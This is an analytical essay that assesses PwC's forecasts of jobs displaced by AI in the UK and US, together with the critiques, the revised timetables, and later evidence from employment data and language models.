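Wood also thought PwC had treated future AI as a simple extension of the AI of 2018. He called it irresponsible to neglect the possibility of faster progress, given the breakthroughs in deep learning since about 2012, the commercial and military rewards for better systems, and the use of AI to improve AI. PwC's model could not easily represent this concern, because in the model more output always brings proportionally more jobs, however capable the machines become. Better AI would displace more jobs, but it would also raise output and so create more jobs.

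His third objection was to the reduction for barriers. He argued that social and organisational factors can speed up adoption as well as slow it down, for example when British firms see foreign rivals using a technology and fear falling behind. Hawksworth and Berriman gave this some support in PwC's own 2017 article, where they wrote that legal and regulatory barriers would probably be overcome in the long run wherever automation was feasible and made economic sense, and that economic barriers would shrink as costs fell. PwC's large allowance for barriers is therefore odd in an estimate that looked twenty years ahead. In PwC's model, competition could easily push displacement above 20%, though not above 30%.

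Wood believed these assumptions had also distorted PwC's policy advice. PwC recommended training and a stronger safety net, but he wanted far more attention to how people would live if many could no longer earn a wage. Doubts about PwC's model are not enough to support that conclusion, because new jobs could fail to replace all those lost without paid work largely disappearing.

That September, Hawksworth made the case for new jobs in a World Economic Forum article, *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing Jobs?*, which did not mention Wood. He argued that successful firms would make higher profits and reinvest much of them, and that competition would eventually force firms to pass most of the benefits on to customers through lower prices. Households could then buy more, and firms would hire workers to meet the demand, especially in areas that are harder to automate. His main example was healthcare,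 where patients want a "human touch" and an ageing population needs more care.

This partly answers Wood's first objection. If people spend their extra income on nursing and social care, firms can't simply meet the demand with more robots. The example is less helpful to PwC's model, which attributes 46% of the growth in health output to AI. An ageing population would need more care with or without AI, so some of those jobs would exist anyway. They could still make up for jobs lost to automation. Frontier Economics reports forecasts in which other trends create enough work to offset automation, even if automation itself creates none.

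Hawksworth did not answer the other two objections. He acknowledged the fear that machines would become cheaper and more capable, but relied on the precedent of steam engines and computers. Someone expecting a break with the past would dispute that this precedent still applies. He mentioned barriers that block or delay automation but not pressures that speed it up. His argument also assumes strong competition. Frontier Economics warned that where employers face little competition for workers, the gains from automation may go into profits instead of wages.

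Even if the totals balance by 2037, the years before then could be difficult. Esposito and Zhang modelled an economy in which firms need time to expand after AI makes them more efficient. In their model, a sudden improvement cut paid hours by 4.6% immediately. When the same improvement was spread over seven years, hours fell by only a quarter of a percent and recovered after about seven years. PwC chose a twenty-year horizon to give both effects time to work, so its neutral result has little bearing on how many people might be out of work in the meantime.

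### From alarm to reassurance

In March 2017, news reports generally led with the jobs at risk. domain-b rounded PwC's 30% up in its headline, *A third of existing UK jobs at risk from robotics and AI* (2017). Insurance Journal (2017) listed the share of jobs at risk in each industry before turning to new jobs under the subheading "The Good News".

Sixteen months later, PwC titled its press release *AI will create as many jobs as it displaces* (2018), and the BBC used almost the same words. Forbes wrote that AI "Won't Kill The Job Market But Keep It Steady". But the trade site Telecoms.com, in *PwC says AI is actually a good thing for jobs* (2018), accused PwC of having "defied logic". MIT Technology Review called the net gain of 0.2 million jobs virtually negligible and advised taking such results with "a big grain of salt", since forecasts nearly twenty years ahead rely on many assumptions.

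PwC had not lowered its estimate of the jobs at high risk. The 30% figure still appeared in the notes to editors at the end of the 2018 press release.

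## Was the timetable plausible, and what has happened since?

PwC's date of the early 2030s has less support than its percentages, because it was not calculated. Hawksworth and Berriman based it on the Oxford study, which gave no time horizon, as PwC noted in its 2021 study for the UK government.

Frey and Osborne added to the confusion in *The Future of Employment* (2013) by calling their probabilities "a rough timeline" and saying they expected machines to take over the high-probability occupations "relatively soon". But a probability of automation is the model's estimate of how likely it is that machines can do a job, not how soon they will do it. Engineers can be 95% sure that a tunnel can be built without knowing whether it will open in 2030 or 2050.

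Frey and Osborne also noticed that few occupations had middling probabilities, and suggested that this gap might be a pause between two waves of automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, thought the gap much more likely came from the type of statistical model and from the experts labelling about half of their 70 occupations automatable. If so, the scores contain no information about timing that PwC could have used.

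### Why employers might wait

In 2017 PwC gave several reasons why automation might arrive late. Real wages in Britain had grown slowly or fallen, and firms could recruit easily, partly from the EU. Hiring another person was often cheaper and safer than paying a large sum upfront for machines that few other firms had tried. PwC expected this to matter in transport, retail, hotels, restaurants and food processing. Transport and retail were also among the sectors where it estimated that the most jobs were at high risk, so employers had little reason to automate some of the jobs that machines could most easily do.

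PwC expected falling prices to weaken these obstacles, but said nobody knew when adoption would take off in industries that used few robots. Old computer systems and organisational inertia could delay it further. So could unclear legal liability. If a driverless car crashes, liability might fall on the carmaker, the sensor supplier, the software company, or a passenger who failed to take the wheel when asked. PwC also expected "powerful vested interests" to resist rapid change, and admitted that full automation might come "significantly later" than the early 2030s.

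This was a fair admission, but it makes the estimate hard to test. If employers have automated only 5% of the jobs PwC counted by 2033, PwC could reply that machines are able to do the rest but employers have chosen not to use them. Settling the matter would require evidence of what machines can do, which a count of jobs lost doesn't provide.

### The three waves

In February 2018 PwC replaced the single date with three overlapping waves. In the algorithm wave, lasting to the early 2020s, computers would take over simple calculations and the analysis of structured data, mainly in finance and similar industries. The augmentation wave, lasting to the late 2020s, would cover filling in forms, exchanging information, and using robots in controlled places such as warehouses. In the autonomy wave, lasting to the mid-2030s, machines would drive vehicles and do other physical work in unpredictable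 surroundings.

| Share of jobs at high risk of automation (cumulative) | By the early 2020s | By the late 2020s | By the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 29 countries | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| United States | 5% | 26% | 38% |
| Clerical workers | 10% | 49% | 54% |

The new timetable was more useful than the old one because PwC specified what should happen first. It also shows that the Oxford scores did little to determine the order in which jobs would be automated. Frey and Osborne had put most transport workers in their first wave, along with office and factory workers. PwC started from the same scores but put transport in its last wave, because it expected driverless vehicles to take until the 2030s to spread through the economy. PwC's order was more cautious, but it came from a judgement about technology that was not part of the scores.

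PwC warned that the precise timings were subject to many uncertainties, and it soon changed them. The July 2019 workshop for the 2021 study improved on the earlier work by asking experts when machines were likely to automate occupations at scale. Their answers were not very firm, though. A majority thought that 9% of the occupations would be automatable within five years and 33% within ten, but when PwC required two-thirds of the experts to agree, the shares fell to 3% and 23%.

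Using the majority view, PwC estimated that AI and related technologies could displace 7% of existing UK jobs (about 2.2 million) after five years, 18% (just under 6 million) after ten and 28% (around 9 million) after twenty. PwC did not repeat the reduction it made in 2018 for barriers to adoption, and it counted every high-risk job as displaced. However, the experts may already have allowed for some barriers when they considered automation "at scale".

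Twenty years from the workshop is 2039. A straight line between PwC's last two figures gives about 23% in 2034, compared with 30% in the 2018 timetable. So in about four years, PwC moved its date for roughly the same share of jobs from the early 2030s to the end of the 2030s. Its figure for the late 2020s hardly changed, and its figure for the first five years rose.

PwC assumed in the study that the number of new jobs would equal the number displaced, so the net effect on employment was zero. It cited its own 2018 estimate, the range of other studies and the experience of earlier technologies. It then worked out which occupations and regions would gain or lose jobs. In one alternative scenario, new jobs arrived late and employment fell for the first five to ten years.

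PwC also used the new dates to suggest why its estimate was higher than those in the OECD studies. The OECD figures of 9% and 14% might cover the jobs that machines would take first, such as clerical work, while PwC's figure included jobs such as driving that would be automated much later. This would reconcile the estimates, but the OECD studies gave no dates, as PwC acknowledged, and PwC still attributed most of the gap to weaker statistical models.

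### No sign of a surge

In 2017 several economists in the United States argued that the fear of automation had no support in the data. When machines replace people and output stays the same, each remaining hour of work produces more, so a surge of automation should speed up productivity growth. Productivity growth had instead slowed. In *Badly Confused Economics*, Baker (2017), of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, put American productivity growth at under 1% a year over the previous decade, down from almost 3% between 1995 and 2005. He found it bizarre that politicians should worry about mass displacement at such a time.

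The Economic Policy Institute's *Robots, or automation, are not the problem* reported that American firms' investment in software grew by about 16% a year between 1995 and 2002, but by only about 4% a year between 2007 and 2016. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, also from the institute, Mishel and Bivens found that about 13% of employment shifted between occupations in a typical decade between 1940 and 1980, but only about 6% in the 2000s. Atkinson (2017), writing for the technology think tank ITIF in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Work*, pointed out that American workers' risk of losing a job to a closure or downsizing was at its lowest for two decades. He also recalled that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

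None of these writers named PwC. Baker's column appeared seven weeks before PwC's article, Atkinson was attacking the World Economic Forum and Frey and Osborne, and Mishel and Bivens were answering a study of industrial robots by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Eichengreen (2017) made much the same argument that December in *Two myths about automation*, using McKinsey and the research firm Forrester as his examples.

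Their argument works well against claims that robots were already transforming the labour market, but less well against PwC, which had made no such claim. In 2017 PwC had explained why British firms were hiring people instead of buying machines, and in 2018 it estimated that only 3% of jobs would be at high risk by the early 2020s. Weak productivity growth in 2017 would be expected whether PwC was right or wrong.

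Baker made a more useful point in response to McKinsey's projection that automation could replace almost a third of jobs by 2030. He calculated that if this happened over twelve years, productivity would grow by just over 3% a year. By the same calculation, if American employers took fifteen years to eliminate the 38% of jobs that PwC rated high-risk, and output stayed level, productivity would grow by about 3.2% a year. For the UK's 30%, the figure is about 2.4%.

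So even the most alarming reading of PwC's American estimate implies productivity growth only slightly faster than in the boom of 1947 to 1973, when, as Baker noted, unemployment was low and wages rose quickly. But that would still be about three times as fast as in the decade before PwC's report. Hawksworth and Berriman gave reasons to think machines would become capable enough for this, but much less reason to think firms would adopt them that fast.

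### Was PwC too cautious?

Chace made the opposite complaint, and he did name PwC. He thought PwC had paid surprisingly little attention to how capable AI would be by 2035. He wrote that AI already recognised images better than people did and was catching up in language, both skills that people use at work every day. He called AI "collar-blind" and thought it entirely possible that by 2035 machines would do most existing jobs, including those in the middle-class professions, better and more cheaply than people.

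Chace based this on computing power, which he expected to double six times by 2035. He also gave the doubling time as eighteen months, which would mean twelve doublings over that period, so by his own figures he understated his case. Atkinson argued instead that progress in chips was slowing and would eventually stop. Neither argument is strong, because nobody knows how many jobs a given increase in computing power would automate.

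But Chace was right about the model. Hawksworth and Berriman said they were anticipating the technology of the early 2030s, yet the 30% was based on the Oxford labels from 2013, so it would have been the same if AI had improved twice as fast. PwC updated the judgements in 2019, but still assumed that for the next twenty years AI would automate particular tasks and not most of what people can do. It called the alternative very unlikely and left it out of the study. That assumption looks much less safe now that a single language model can write software, draft a contract and explain a medical scan.

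Chace also worried that improved machines would take the new jobs as well as the old ones, and David Wood made the same argument the following year. Chace doubted that there would be many new jobs anyway, citing Gerald Huff's finding that 80% of the jobs Americans did in 2014 had already existed in 1914. That statistic is weaker support than it seems, because old occupations can grow, and PwC expected most replacement jobs to be of existing kinds, such as nursing.

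The investor Kai-Fu Lee also thought PwC's figure too low, though he preferred it to the other estimates. In *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, Lee accepted 38% as a reasonable guess for cases where a machine replaces a worker one for one. He then added about 10% for companies that build a business without the workers. His best example is Toutiao, a Chinese news app with no editors. An editor's job includes dozens of tasks that an algorithm could not do at the time, so the job would count as safe under a task-based estimate. Toutiao's founders used an algorithm to choose stories that readers would like, without trying to automate those tasks, and rival publishers then had to compete with a company that paid no editors.

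This is a good objection to PwC's method, which assumes that a machine can threaten a job only if it can do that job. However, the extra 10% is only Lee's estimate, and he gave no calculation for it. He also did not expect job losses on the scale of his combined figure of 40% to 50%, because he thought regulation, social friction and inertia would slow them greatly and new jobs would offset some of them.

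### A test against employment

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, checked Frey and Osborne's predictions against what happened to 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Coelli and Borland did find a clearer pattern when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the 70% cutoff: occupations with higher scores grew more slowly. But economists already had a simpler way to predict this, based on how routine the work is. Employment in routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, while the other broad groups grew by about 11% or 12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for how routine the work was, the Oxford scores did not reliably improve the prediction.

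The predictions failed most strikingly for personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life. Frey and Osborne had put them at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, reported from a similar test for Europe that occupations Frey and Osborne had considered automatable were more likely to grow slowly or shrink, but the average decline was just 2%.

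Coelli and Borland did not treat the Oxford study as a forecast of job losses because, as they explained in *Behind those headlines* (2019), replacing workers also takes investment, government permission and staff who can install and maintain the machines. They asked only whether the scores helped to explain which occupations did better or worse. Even that is a hard test, because employment also depends on demand. An ageing population, for example, needs more care aides whether or not a robot could eventually do the work.

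They did not test PwC's estimates, so any conclusion about PwC is an inference. Its 2017 and 2018 estimates were trained on the same scores, and if those scores are poor predictors of which occupations will shrink, the estimates have a weak basis. PwC might have done somewhat better because it added information about workers' tasks, including how routine they were, but nobody seems to have checked. The period is also too early to be strong evidence against PwC, which expected only 5% of American jobs to be at high risk by the early 2020s.

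Total employment is an even rougher test. PwC pointed out in 2021 that the UK employment rate had reached a record 76.5% at the end of 2019. Employment did not collapse in the first years after the 2017 article, but PwC had not predicted that it would. The pandemic followed within months, then a burst of inflation, and both affected employment for reasons unrelated to AI.

Both occupational tests end in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, at least one of Coelli and Borland's criticisms has become weaker. They thought the Oxford experts were wrong to label accountants automatable, because accountants interpret information and people usually regarded interpretation as beyond AI. Language models now interpret documents routinely. This does not mean accountants will lose their jobs, but it makes the label more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

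### Graduates and drivers

Language models are a bigger problem for PwC's ranking of workers than for its total. In 2017 PwC put 12% of UK graduates at high risk, against 46% of people with GCSEs or less. It explained in 2018 that some work was hard to automate because it relied on social skills and literacy. By its own figures, professionals spent almost twice the average share of their time on literacy tasks. Reading and writing, the tasks that language models do best, had lowered graduates' estimated risk in PwC's model because the occupations that the Oxford experts considered safe involve a lot of both.

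Baker had warned about this in February 2017, again without mentioning PwC. He saw no reason to believe technology would favour the highly skilled, and expected it to affect doctors' diagnoses and lawyers' research as readily as factory work. His and Chace's predictions have been a better guide to what AI can do than PwC's education figures.

PwC's timetable holds up better than its final ranking. It expected computers to reach information work first and physical work last, with clerical workers the most exposed until the late 2020s and women more affected than men in the early waves. In the 2021 study, it put nearly three-quarters of customer service jobs at high risk within twenty years. This fits language models well, although PwC did not foresee how much they would affect more skilled office work. In 2018 it expected machines to take over repeatable programming during the 2020s, but in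 2021 it listed programmers among the workers AI would assist in the autonomy wave, which it did not expect to mature until the 2030s. AI tools were writing large amounts of software well before then.

The gap between 12% and 46% also depends heavily on that last wave. PwC expected men with little education to be among the least affected at first, and to become the most exposed only when machines could drive and do other manual work across the economy. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but that is still far short of automated haulage across a country. In its 2021 study, PwC expected substantial losses among truck and taxi drivers only towards the end of the twenty-year period it covered, so in late 2026 it is too early to say that this part of the forecast has failed.

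It is also too early to conclude that graduates will lose more jobs than drivers. A job is exposed to AI if AI can do a good part of the work, but an exposed job may survive. Suppose a solicitor spends half the week reading past cases and a language model cuts this to an hour. The firm could take on more clients, lower its fees, or decide not to replace the next solicitor who leaves. The solicitor's job is equally exposed whichever it chooses, but only the last choice removes a job. PwC expected the first outcome for lawyers, and predicted net job gains for professionals as a group. McKinsey's 2025 figure of 57% of American work hours also measures exposure, and does not measure which choice firms are making.

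Baker suggested that the two rankings might differ partly because highly paid professionals have the political power to block technologies that threaten their income. He argued that they had mostly done so until then. If doctors and lawyers can keep rules that require a licensed person to sign off their work, they may keep their jobs long after machines can do much of it, but cashiers and warehouse workers have no such protection.
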